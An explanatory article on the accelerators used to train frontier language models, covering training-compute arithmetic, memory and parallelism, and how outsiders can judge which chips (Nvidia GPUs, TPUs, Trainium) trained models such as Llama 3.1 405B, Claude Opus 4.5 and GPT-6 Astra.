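# Which hardware frontier language models are trained on

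## What does training a frontier language model demand of the hardware?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software feeds the network trillions of tokens, measures how well it predicts each next one, and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to improve its predictions. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time of its release, takes tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a November 2026 overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

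Most of these accelerators are Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from chips for computer graphics), Google Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), or Amazon Trainium chips. AMD's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips have smaller roles. A chip's suitability for training depends on how fast it multiplies matrices, how much fast memory sits beside the processor, and how quickly it can exchange data with other chips.

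### One training step

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, networks made of many similar layers, each with several large matrices of weights. A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips turn a batch of text into a matrix with one row per token and multiply it by each layer's weight matrices in turn. The last layer produces probabilities for each next token, and the loss measures how far these are from the text that actually followed. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order to compute the gradients, which are how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally, an optimiser, usually Adam or a variant of it, uses the gradients to update every weight. Meta's flagship model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, used batches of about 16 million tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so its training took roughly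 a million steps.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works out how much there is. Multiplying a matrix of N rows and P columns by one of P rows and M columns takes 2NPM floating-point operations (FLOP), because each entry of the result takes P multiplications and about as many additions. If N is the number of tokens and P × M the number of weights, the forward pass takes two FLOP per weight per token. The backward pass takes four, because it involves two multiplications of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the previous layer uses to continue the calculation. The other operations in a layer, such as rescaling its outputs, handle each number only a few times and require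 little computation by comparison.

Matrix multiplication also suits hardware unusually well. If the matrices double in each dimension, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the data only fourfold. With large enough matrices, a chip can spend its time calculating instead of waiting for memory.

### How much arithmetic a training run takes

Adding the two passes gives the standard rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

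EleutherAI, a research group, credits the rule to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind on how models improve with scale. The rule leaves out attention, which compares each token with others in the same sequence and takes computation that grows with the square of the sequence length. The textbook estimates the ratio of attention to all other computation as T/8D, where T is the sequence length and D is the width of the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and did much of its training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so attention added about 6% to the rest of the computation. By this formula, attention would take as much computation as everything else at about 131,000 tokens, a length Meta used for one stage of training.

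For mixture-of-experts models, the rule counts only the active parameters. Each layer holds many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The weights a token skips require no arithmetic for that token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates that training Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters of which 13 billion are active, on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high.

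Llama 3.1 405B is an old model by now, but it makes a good worked example because its inputs are public and every token passes through all its weights. It has 405 billion parameters, and the web notes *Llama 3.1* give its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the compute budget in Meta's own paper. Meta ran the job on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Nvidia puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. No real training run sustains the peak, and the share that a run does achieve is its utilisation, which in Meta's case was between 38 and 43%. At 40%:

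3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 5.9 million seconds, or about 68 days

That is just under 27 million GPU-hours. Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million for the 405B model, roughly 15% more. Utilisation over all the reported hours is closer to 35% than 40%. Stoppages for failed hardware probably account for some of the difference, and the slower stage with long sequences or fine-tuning after the main run may also contribute. The agreement is good for a calculation with five inputs. The difference gives a sense of the error to expect when applying the same method to a model whose developer has disclosed less.

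Now take a current illustration, which stands for no particular model: a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each GPU in the GB200 version. At 40% utilisation:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

So a run with more than two and a half times the arithmetic of Llama 3.1 405B would finish in about a sixth of the time. The weakest assumption in this estimate is the 40% utilisation. Utilisation was higher on older, smaller clusters. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for the 65-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, which Meta trained on 2,048 Nvidia A100s. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software,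 reports 857 trillion FLOP/s per Blackwell GPU, or 34% of the peak, when training the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200s. At that speed the run would take 13 or 14 days instead of 12, and utilisation may well be lower on 100,000 GPUs than on 256.

### Number formats and quoted speeds

Both examples use speeds for BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they use less memory and network bandwidth, and a chip can fit more multipliers for them on the same area of silicon. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. The H100's peak rises from 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 to 1,979 trillion in FP8. The GB200's rises from 2,500 trillion in BF16 to 5,000 trillion in FP8 and 10,000 trillion in FP4.

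A quoted speed therefore means little unless the reader knows its format and whether it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips weights that are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary training does not use sparsity. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, list 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16 with sparsity. That is 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, twice the figure in the example above. A separate summary, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, lists both speeds and gives the dense one as 180 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The same GPU's headline speed is eight times higher in sparse FP4 than in dense BF16.

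Training runs also don't get the full benefit of the shorter formats. The table compares peak and measured speeds in trillions of FLOP/s per GPU. The Llama figures come from Meta's run on 16,384 GPUs with 8,192-token sequences, and the DeepSeek-V3 figures come from the Megatron Core benchmarks.

| Model | GPU | Format | Dense peak | Measured | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | BF16 | 989 | 400 | 41% |
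| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 368 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | BF16 | 2,500 | 857 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | FP8 | 5,000 | 1,048 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | FP8 | 5,000 | 1,233 | 25% |

Moving from BF16 to FP8 on the GB200 doubled the peak speed but raised the measured speed by only 22%. Some parts of each training step, such as exchanging data between chips, gain little from faster multipliers. More surprisingly, on the H100, DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 ran slower than Llama in BF16. The software and clusters differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but according to the Megatron Core paper, models like DeepSeek-V3 are hard on hardware because their many experts fill the memory, routing sends tokens back and forth across the network, and each expert's multiplications are small.

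The last row also points to memory. The GB300 ran 18% faster than the GB200, although the two have the same BF16 and FP8 peaks, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The GB300 has about 50% more memory (278 usable gigabytes against 186) and a higher power limit, and one or both probably explain the speedup.

### Memory

The weights are only a small part of what a chip has to store during training. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in large training runs, set out the usual accounting. With 16-bit arithmetic and the Adam optimiser, each parameter needs:

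- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, so that tiny updates do not vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.5 terabytes for 405 billion parameters. Each H100 in Meta's cluster had 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory packaged beside the processor, so the training state alone would fill the memory of 81 H100s. Some setups need less. The figure in the Google DeepMind textbook is 10 bytes per parameter, which excludes the 32-bit copy and the gradients. Even at that figure, the largest model that fits on one TPU v5p with 96 gigabytes has about 9 billion parameters.

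Training also requires memory for the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and batches of 4 million tokens, for which keeping every intermediate result would take 84 terabytes. Developers usually keep only some of them and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. On chips with more memory, they can recompute less. *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, Nvidia's benchmark for training that model, needs at least 576 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, seven times as many as the training state alone would fill.

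A fast chip with too little memory is therefore a poor training chip, and HBM is one of the scarcest parts of an accelerator.

### Splitting the work across chips

No single chip can hold a frontier model during training, so developers split the model across chips. They combine several methods, and each puts different traffic on the network.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process their own share of the batch. The copies must then combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. They normally do this with an all-reduce, which sums the gradients from every chip and returns the total to each one. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of N chips sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, so the traffic per chip levels off at about twice that size as N grows. Most of the exchange can happen while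 the backward pass is still running. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, stores only a slice of the weights and optimiser state on each chip and collects a layer's full weights just before they are needed.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips. Each chip computes part of every multiplication, and the chips must then exchange activations within every layer. The next multiplication cannot start until the data arrive, so network delays directly slow the calculation. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that on a TPU v5p, tensor parallelism stops being worthwhile for most models beyond 8 to 16 chips.

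Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. It creates the least network traffic, because only the activations at the boundaries between groups cross the network. But it leaves chips idle, because the last group can't start until the first data reach it, and the first group then waits for the backward pass to return. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces keeps more groups busy at once.

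Expert parallelism, which is specific to mixture-of-experts models, places different experts on different chips. Each mixture-of-experts layer then requires two exchanges between chips, one to send tokens to their experts and one to send them back. Any chip may need to send to any other.

Meta combined these methods to train Llama 3.1 405B. It split each matrix 8 ways (tensor parallelism) and the layers 16 ways, and ran 128 copies of the model, using 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. The traffic can be estimated from the published settings. Each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters, so exchanging gradients in 32 bits and weights in 16 bits with the other copies took roughly 19 gigabytes per step. Tensor parallelism required far more, around 240 gigabytes per GPU per step, because each copy processed about 131,000 tokens per step, one full set of activations for those tokens takes 4.3 gigabytes,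 and each GPU made about eight exchanges for each of its eight layers.

The cluster's general network ran at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second between GPUs. At that rate, the data-parallel traffic takes about 0.4 seconds of a roughly six-second step, and much of it can overlap with computation. The tensor-parallel traffic would take nearly five seconds, and computation would have to wait for it. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside each eight-GPU server, where Nvidia's much faster NVLink connects the chips, and used data parallelism across the building.

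A scale-up network such as NVLink provides the fastest links in a cluster and lets a group of accelerators work almost as one. In the GB200 NVL72, the group has grown from 8 GPUs to 72. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, about 18 times that of its 400-gigabit link to the rest of the data centre. Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from this, since their experts can be spread over dozens of chips without any token leaving the rack. Google's TPUs form larger groups by linking neighbouring chips directly.

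Adding chips does not speed up training indefinitely, even on a good network. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the total batch the same, so each copy of the model had half as much to do per step, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. A larger batch would have avoided that, but according to the textbook, very large batches bring diminishing returns and can make training unstable.

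### Pretraining, rollouts and inference

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and usually the largest training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is a form of inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. It puts a different load on a chip than pretraining does.

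Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, attributes the difference to the shape of the matrices. In pretraining, thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together, so each weight that the chip fetches from memory is used in thousands of multiplications, and arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs. Processing a user's prompt works the same way, but the model generates its answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips must read all the active weights again and use each of them once.

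In an idealised case, a GB200 rack running Llama 3.1 405B one token at a time would leave its multipliers idle more than 99% of the time. The model's weights occupy 810 gigabytes in BF16, and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so reading them takes 1.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 5 microseconds. Operators therefore generate many answers together, so that each reading of the weights serves several hundred tokens. Memory limits how many answers they can generate at once, because each needs its own cache of intermediate results. The textbook's example, a mid-sized model with 8,000 tokens of context, needs 8 gibibytes per answer, and about twenty of those would fill a GB200, leaving no room for weights. Newer designs shrink the cache. Llama 3.1 405B's is one-sixteenth of the size its 128 attention heads would otherwise require.

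Rollouts share these limits with everyday inference, but no user is waiting for them, so a developer can batch them more heavily and accept slower replies. The scored attempts then go through forward and backward passes like those of pretraining, and the chips that generate the next round need the updated weights. Apart from this exchange, generating rollouts and updating the weights are fairly separate jobs, and the arithmetic doesn't require the same kind of chip for both. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's development, more than one kind of chip can correctly be said to have trained it.

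### GPUs and chips built around a large matrix unit

All these accelerators multiply matrices in dedicated circuits, but they arrange them differently. A GPU has many small, largely independent processors. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) counts 528 such units on an H100, each with its own small matrix unit and scheduler, against 8 comparable vector units on a TPU v5p. A TPU concentrates its arithmetic in a few large grids of multipliers, 128 by 128 or, in a later version, 256 by 256. According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, the weights stay in the grid while the activations stream through, and each cell multiplies, adds and passes the result to its neighbour without going back to memory. Amazon's Trainium follows the same principle. TPUs and Trainium chips use less of their silicon for control and come close to their peak speed when the matrices are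 large and regular, but matrices smaller than the grid leave part of it unused. The GPU's many units handle irregular work and new kinds of operation better, though programmers find it harder to reach peak speed on them.

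## How can outsiders tell which chips a model was trained on?

For most frontier models, outsiders cannot tell for certain. Meta published the type and number of chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but many developers publish neither. The remaining evidence comes from securities filings, chip sellers, journalists and estimates of who owns which chips. Most of it concerns all of a company's hardware rather than the chips used for a particular model.

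### What "trained on" can mean

The phrase "trained on" is ambiguous because rollouts and weight updates can run on different chips. Suppose a developer uses TPUs to pretrain a model on text that includes synthetic data from an older model running on Nvidia GPUs. Then, during reinforcement learning, Trainium chips generate the rollouts while TPUs continue to update the weights. Google, Amazon and Nvidia could each say that their chips helped train the model.

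In the narrowest sense, the model was trained only on the TPUs, which calculated its weight updates. That definition leaves out the rollouts, although the model learns directly from them and generating them may take much of the computation in reinforcement learning. A definition that covered everything the model learned from would also include the Nvidia GPUs, and the question would then have a simple answer for few models.

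A developer may also use the same chips for training and inference at different times of day. Semafor reported that Anthropic used most of the Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, Amazon's group of AI data centres, for inference and a portion of them for training runs in the evening. Anthropic paused those runs in the daytime, when demand for inference rose.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

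The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's technical report or model card | The chips that trained a named model, sometimes with their number and hours | Later training stages and synthetic data |
| Securities filing | The chip families a company uses or has ordered | Which chips trained which model |
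| Chip seller's announcement | That a named customer uses the chips | Which model, which stage and how large a share |
| Press report from unnamed sources | Details that no company has published | Whether the source is right |
| Chips a company owns or rents | What the company could have trained on | Whether it did |

The sources are ordered by reliability. A press report may name both a model and the chip it was trained on, while a filing may list only a company's suppliers, so the most specific claims often rest on weak evidence.

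Readers can check the numbers in a good technical report against each other, as with the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. They can't do this with a model card whose only hardware detail is the chip's name, but the card still comes from the people who ran the training.

Companies have a strong reason to be careful in securities filings, because United States law makes them liable for material misstatements. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before its planned stock market listing, carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the filing describes software that assigns workloads to Trainium chips, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. This is strong evidence that Anthropic uses all four, but "workloads" includes inference,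 so it does not show that AMD GPUs have trained a Claude model.

The filing also divides Anthropic's computing costs by purpose. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. That makes it more likely that any large block of Anthropic's chips did some development work. But research and development includes experiments and abandoned models, and the cost division doesn't show which chips were used for each purpose.

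A developer's blog posts rank just below its filings as evidence, since the company knows the facts but usually takes less legal care over the wording. Chip sellers know less about what their customers do, and they are advertising. Amazon, for example, announced that Anthropic was using Project Rainier to "build and deploy" Claude. Amazon probably didn't invent this, since Anthropic could contradict it. But "build" could refer to pretraining, rollouts or fine-tuning, and "Claude" could mean any of several models. Google both sells chips and develops models, so its statements about its own models are more authoritative, but they can be just as broad. Google writes in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* that it trains its models on "the newest TPU generations", which could mean more than one generation.

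Readers cannot judge what an unnamed source knew or wanted. The outlet's track record helps a little. SemiAnalysis says in *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) that it predicted in early September 2025 that Anthropic would take at least a million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. Large purchases usually become public eventually, but claims about how a particular model was trained may never be confirmed or refuted, so it is hard for anyone to build a track record on them.

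The least reliable method is to infer a model's training hardware from the chips its developer owns, partly because even the number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates how many chips companies own from chip makers' revenue, buyers' capital spending and the work of financial analysts. One analyst firm, Omdia, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) in 2024. Meta had said in January of that year that it planned to buy 340,000, but it never confirmed whether it did.

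Owners and users are also often different companies. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, although Anthropic trains on both. Ownership is more useful for ruling out chips that a company has no access to, but even that is difficult because any developer can rent chips from a cloud provider.

### An audit of open models

Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, tested whether developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, disclose more. They studied the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The team came from Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank.

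For each model, the researchers gathered the model card and any linked paper and code repository. A program searched each text for terms associated with particular chips. Terms such as "cuda" (Nvidia's programming platform), "rocm" (AMD) or "libtpu" (Google) could be enough to identify the chipmaker. When the program found only weaker evidence, the researchers used a language model to classify the chips.

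More than 40% of the models had no recoverable signal of their training hardware. Nvidia signals appeared for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. If each model counts only once, less than 20% had signals for any other maker. For closed models, Ríos and colleagues cite Epoch AI's database of notable models, which records training hardware for only 38% of them. They infer that the share of developers who report it themselves is lower still. The 38% may be a poor guide to the newest models because the database goes back many years. An older count by Epoch AI includes 68 models trained on the V100, a GPU Nvidia introduced in 2017.

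The audit's main figures are weak evidence about frontier models, because downloads do not measure capability. Hugging Face listed 4.8 million downloads for one of Google's image classifiers, which has 86.6 million parameters and was last updated in 2023. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 4,600 times as many parameters, but each would count as one model in a count of models.

The search terms are a more serious problem. Many model cards include sample code that loads the model onto a "cuda" device. This code shows users how to run the model on an Nvidia GPU, but it doesn't indicate which chips the model was trained on. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning framework, also uses the name "cuda" for AMD GPUs. In their appendix, Ríos and colleagues also list Apple's Core ML, Qualcomm's Snapdragon and Amazon's Inferentia as strong signals. Core ML and Snapdragon are mostly used to run models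 on phones and laptops, and Inferentia is an inference chip.

The true share of models with no disclosure is therefore probably above 40%, and the Nvidia count probably includes models whose developers never said what they trained on. The audit may also have missed some Nvidia disclosures, because its list of Nvidia product names has no Blackwell data-centre GPUs. The audit gives no error rate for its classifications, but its code and data are public, so others could measure one.

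Ríos and colleagues also mapped which developers use which chips, but their account of Meta is misleading. They write that most American firms use Nvidia chips, while Google uses its own hardware and Meta uses "a combination of Google and AMD chips". Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes training on Nvidia H100s, and Epoch AI says Meta relies primarily on Nvidia. Ríos and colleagues may have meant chips that Meta uses in addition to Nvidia's. Their map required only one public source for each link between a developer and a chip, so a minor supplier could appear alongside a major one.

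Zhipu AI was the only notable Chinese developer whose training documents were found to mention Huawei's Ascend chips. Many news reports say DeepSeek also uses them, but its model cards and technical reports do not confirm this.

### The case of Claude Opus 4.5

A claim about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, shows how the ranking works. The technology news site VentureBeat stated that Anthropic trained the model on Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, and not on Nvidia hardware. This statement combines three claims: that Anthropic trained the model on TPUs, that those TPUs were Ironwood chips, and that it used no Nvidia GPUs for the training.

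Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. It did not specify which chips it used for which models, but Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on "multiple types of hardware including TPUs".

The evidence for Ironwood is much weaker. Anthropic and Google announced their deal for up to a million TPUs in October 2025, and Opus 4.5 was available by 28 November. Training and testing a frontier model usually takes months, so chips delivered under that deal are unlikely to have done most of the training. Anthropic could have had earlier access to Ironwood or used an older generation of TPU.

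No public evidence supports the third claim, that no Nvidia GPU took part. Establishing it would require a statement from Anthropic covering every stage of this model's training. VentureBeat names no source for the claim, though its article cites SemiAnalysis on the cost of TPUs. The SemiAnalysis piece says in passing that Opus 4.5 was "trained on TPU", but it also includes more careful wording about multiple types of hardware. VentureBeat may have taken the looser phrase to mean that only TPUs were used.

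The claim also leaves out Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic has called Amazon's cloud division its "primary training and cloud provider", while SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic's TPUs as mainly for training. Both can be true, because a company can train on more than one supplier's chips and Amazon's cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs. But neither description identifies the chips behind Opus 4.5. The best-supported answer is that some of its training was done on TPUs and the rest is unknown. Ríos and colleagues similarly concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI both have public links to Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, but that neither discloses which chips trained which model.

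### Reasons for silence and for disclosure

Developers do not often explain why they withhold this information. OpenAI did in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for omitting the hardware, the model's size and most other training details.

Anthropic's securities filing suggests a more specific commercial motive for secrecy. According to Forlini, the filing warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with computing power and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its needs and use this in their own strategies. The warning is addressed to investors and isn't given as a reason for silence about training chips. Developers may also stay quiet to protect their bargaining position. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware before it had deployed any TPUs, because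 it could credibly threaten to switch. A developer that published exactly how much it depends on one supplier might find such threats harder to make.

Ríos and colleagues argue that developers should disclose both training and inference hardware when they release a model, partly because the same model can behave differently on different chips. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the small differences can build up over a model's layers. The audit cites research that found that accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of inference hardware, and that performance fell when a model trained on one platform ran on another.

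Its most striking example is less convincing. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored from roughly 0 to 85% on the science test GPQA Diamond, depending on which company was running it. Random guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options, so a score near zero points to failed requests or unreadable answers rather than rounding. The variation is a good reason for providers to disclose how they run a model, but it has little to do with the chips the model was trained on.

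The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to slow AI development there. If developers do not disclose which chips they train models on, outsiders cannot easily measure how much Chinese companies still depend on American chips, or how vulnerable developers in any country are to a supply disruption.

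## What do OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft train on?

All four companies train mainly on Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have also designed their own accelerators, but mostly for inference or, in Meta's case, for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The evidence is best for OpenAI, whose executives have named the site and approximate number of GPUs used to train its September 2026 flagship. There is much less evidence for Meta's newest models.

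### OpenAI's recent models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing before the launch, research vice president Aidan Clark said that OpenAI had pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site of Stargate, its programme of very large data centres, according to 吕 (2026), *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the same number and calls the run OpenAI's largest ever. Brockman repeated the number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

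The 100,000-GPU figure comes from executives talking to journalists, which is weaker evidence than a technical report, but both men were in a position to know. Clark tied the figure to pretraining alone. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits the model to work on reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI could have generated the reinforcement learning rollouts on other machines.

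A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the training hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72" in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Grace Blackwell systems pair Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processors, and the name covers both the GB200 and the GB300. The GB200 is more likely, because in April 2026 OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described the flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as running GB200 systems. However, OpenAI has planned other Stargate sites in Texas, and the reports of the briefing do not name Abilene.

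Huang also wrote that 400,000 more GPUs would come online next. 박 (2026) notes in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, that Huang gave no date or purpose for them. The GPUs could serve users, run experiments or train a successor, so the post doesn't show that OpenAI's next model will use 500,000 GPUs.

The GPU count is also not enough to calculate the run's total compute, which depends on how long the run lasted. For example, at the speed Nvidia measured for DeepSeek-V3 in BF16, 100,000 GB200s would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, nearly six times the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

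OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on Nvidia GB200 systems in Oracle's cloud at Abilene, but it did not say how many it used. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) adds that OpenAI also trained its past models on Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

In Nvidia's *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, Eassa writes that OpenAI "trained and deployed" GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on Nvidia systems including Hopper GPUs and GB200 NVL72 racks. That wording doesn't distinguish the training hardware from the deployment hardware. OpenAI may have used both generations for both purposes, or trained mostly on one and served users from the other.

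These statements do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the later version of Astra. If OpenAI made it by training the September model further, it builds on the same 100,000-GPU run, but if OpenAI pretrained it from scratch, the number of GPUs could be quite different. Either way, the hardware was most likely Nvidia GPUs, because OpenAI (2026) wrote in March that its "training fleet" and most of its inference ran on them.

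### The NVL72 rack

PC Gamer's article took Huang's number to mean 100,000 server racks, which would hold 7.2 million GPUs at 72 per rack. A GB200 NVL72 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would need about 12 gigawatts before cooling. In January 2025, OpenAI set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts across the whole United States by 2029. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reads the post as referring to GPUs, which matches OpenAI's own number. At 72 per rack, 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks.

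An NVL72 rack contains 18 trays that each hold four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace processors, plus nine trays of NVLink switches. Copper cables connect every GPU to every switch chip, so any two GPUs in the rack can exchange data at full speed without using the data centre's general network. The trays are packed too densely for air cooling, so they are cooled with liquid.

The 72 GPUs together have about 13.4 terabytes of usable high-bandwidth memory. The 6.5 terabytes of weights, gradients and optimiser state for Llama 3.1 405B would fit in half a rack but fill more than ten of the eight-GPU H100 servers that Meta used.

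Nvidia's benchmark results suggest that this design matters for speed. Eassa reports that GB200 NVL72 systems trained the largest model in MLPerf, an industry-standard set of tests, three times as fast as Hopper systems. Peak BF16 and FP8 speeds were only about 2.5 times as high as Hopper's. If the comparison used equal numbers of GPUs, the rest of the gain probably came from the larger NVLink group, the extra memory or shorter number formats. Nvidia also says performance per dollar nearly doubled, which implies that the newer hardware cost a little over one and a half times as much.

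### OpenAI's other accelerators

In the March announcement, OpenAI listed Nvidia, AMD, Trainium, Cerebras and its own chip with Broadcom as its sources of silicon. Its training fleet ran on Nvidia GPUs at the time, so the others can have had little or no part in training. They may have generated rollouts, though, if OpenAI doesn't count the machines that do this as part of its training fleet.

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its Broadcom chip for language-model inference, on 24 June 2026. Broadcom designs custom chips for other companies and also works with Google on TPUs. OpenAI and Broadcom took Jalapeño from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models, and plan to deploy several generations of it at gigawatt scale. OpenAI says early tests show substantially better performance per watt than the current state of the art. Jalapeño is very unlikely to have been used to pretrain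 Astra, because the chip was still in early testing when OpenAI unveiled it, only ten weeks before Astra's release.

Cerebras makes unusually large chips, each nearly the size of a whole silicon wafer. Its January 2026 deal with OpenAI covers 750 megawatts for inference, according to a headline by Carroll, the editor of Converge! Network Digest.

Amazon's contribution is larger and less clearly limited to inference. *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Amazon will supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity under a February 2026 agreement. One use is inference. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, said in an April interview with Stratechery that OpenAI models offered through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, would run on a mixture of Trainium chips and GPUs, with Trainium's share growing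 over time. He also said that Trainium is useful for training, so OpenAI could later train on some of the 2 gigawatts, but this is not evidence that it does. OpenAI's contract with AMD also leaves open whether OpenAI will use the chips for training.

OpenAI plans to train on Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* sets out 3 gigawatts of Rubin capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts for training. If each GPU takes 3 to 4 kilowatts including its share of networking and cooling, which is a rough assumption, the training capacity would power 500,000 to 670,000 GPUs, at least five times the number used for Astra.

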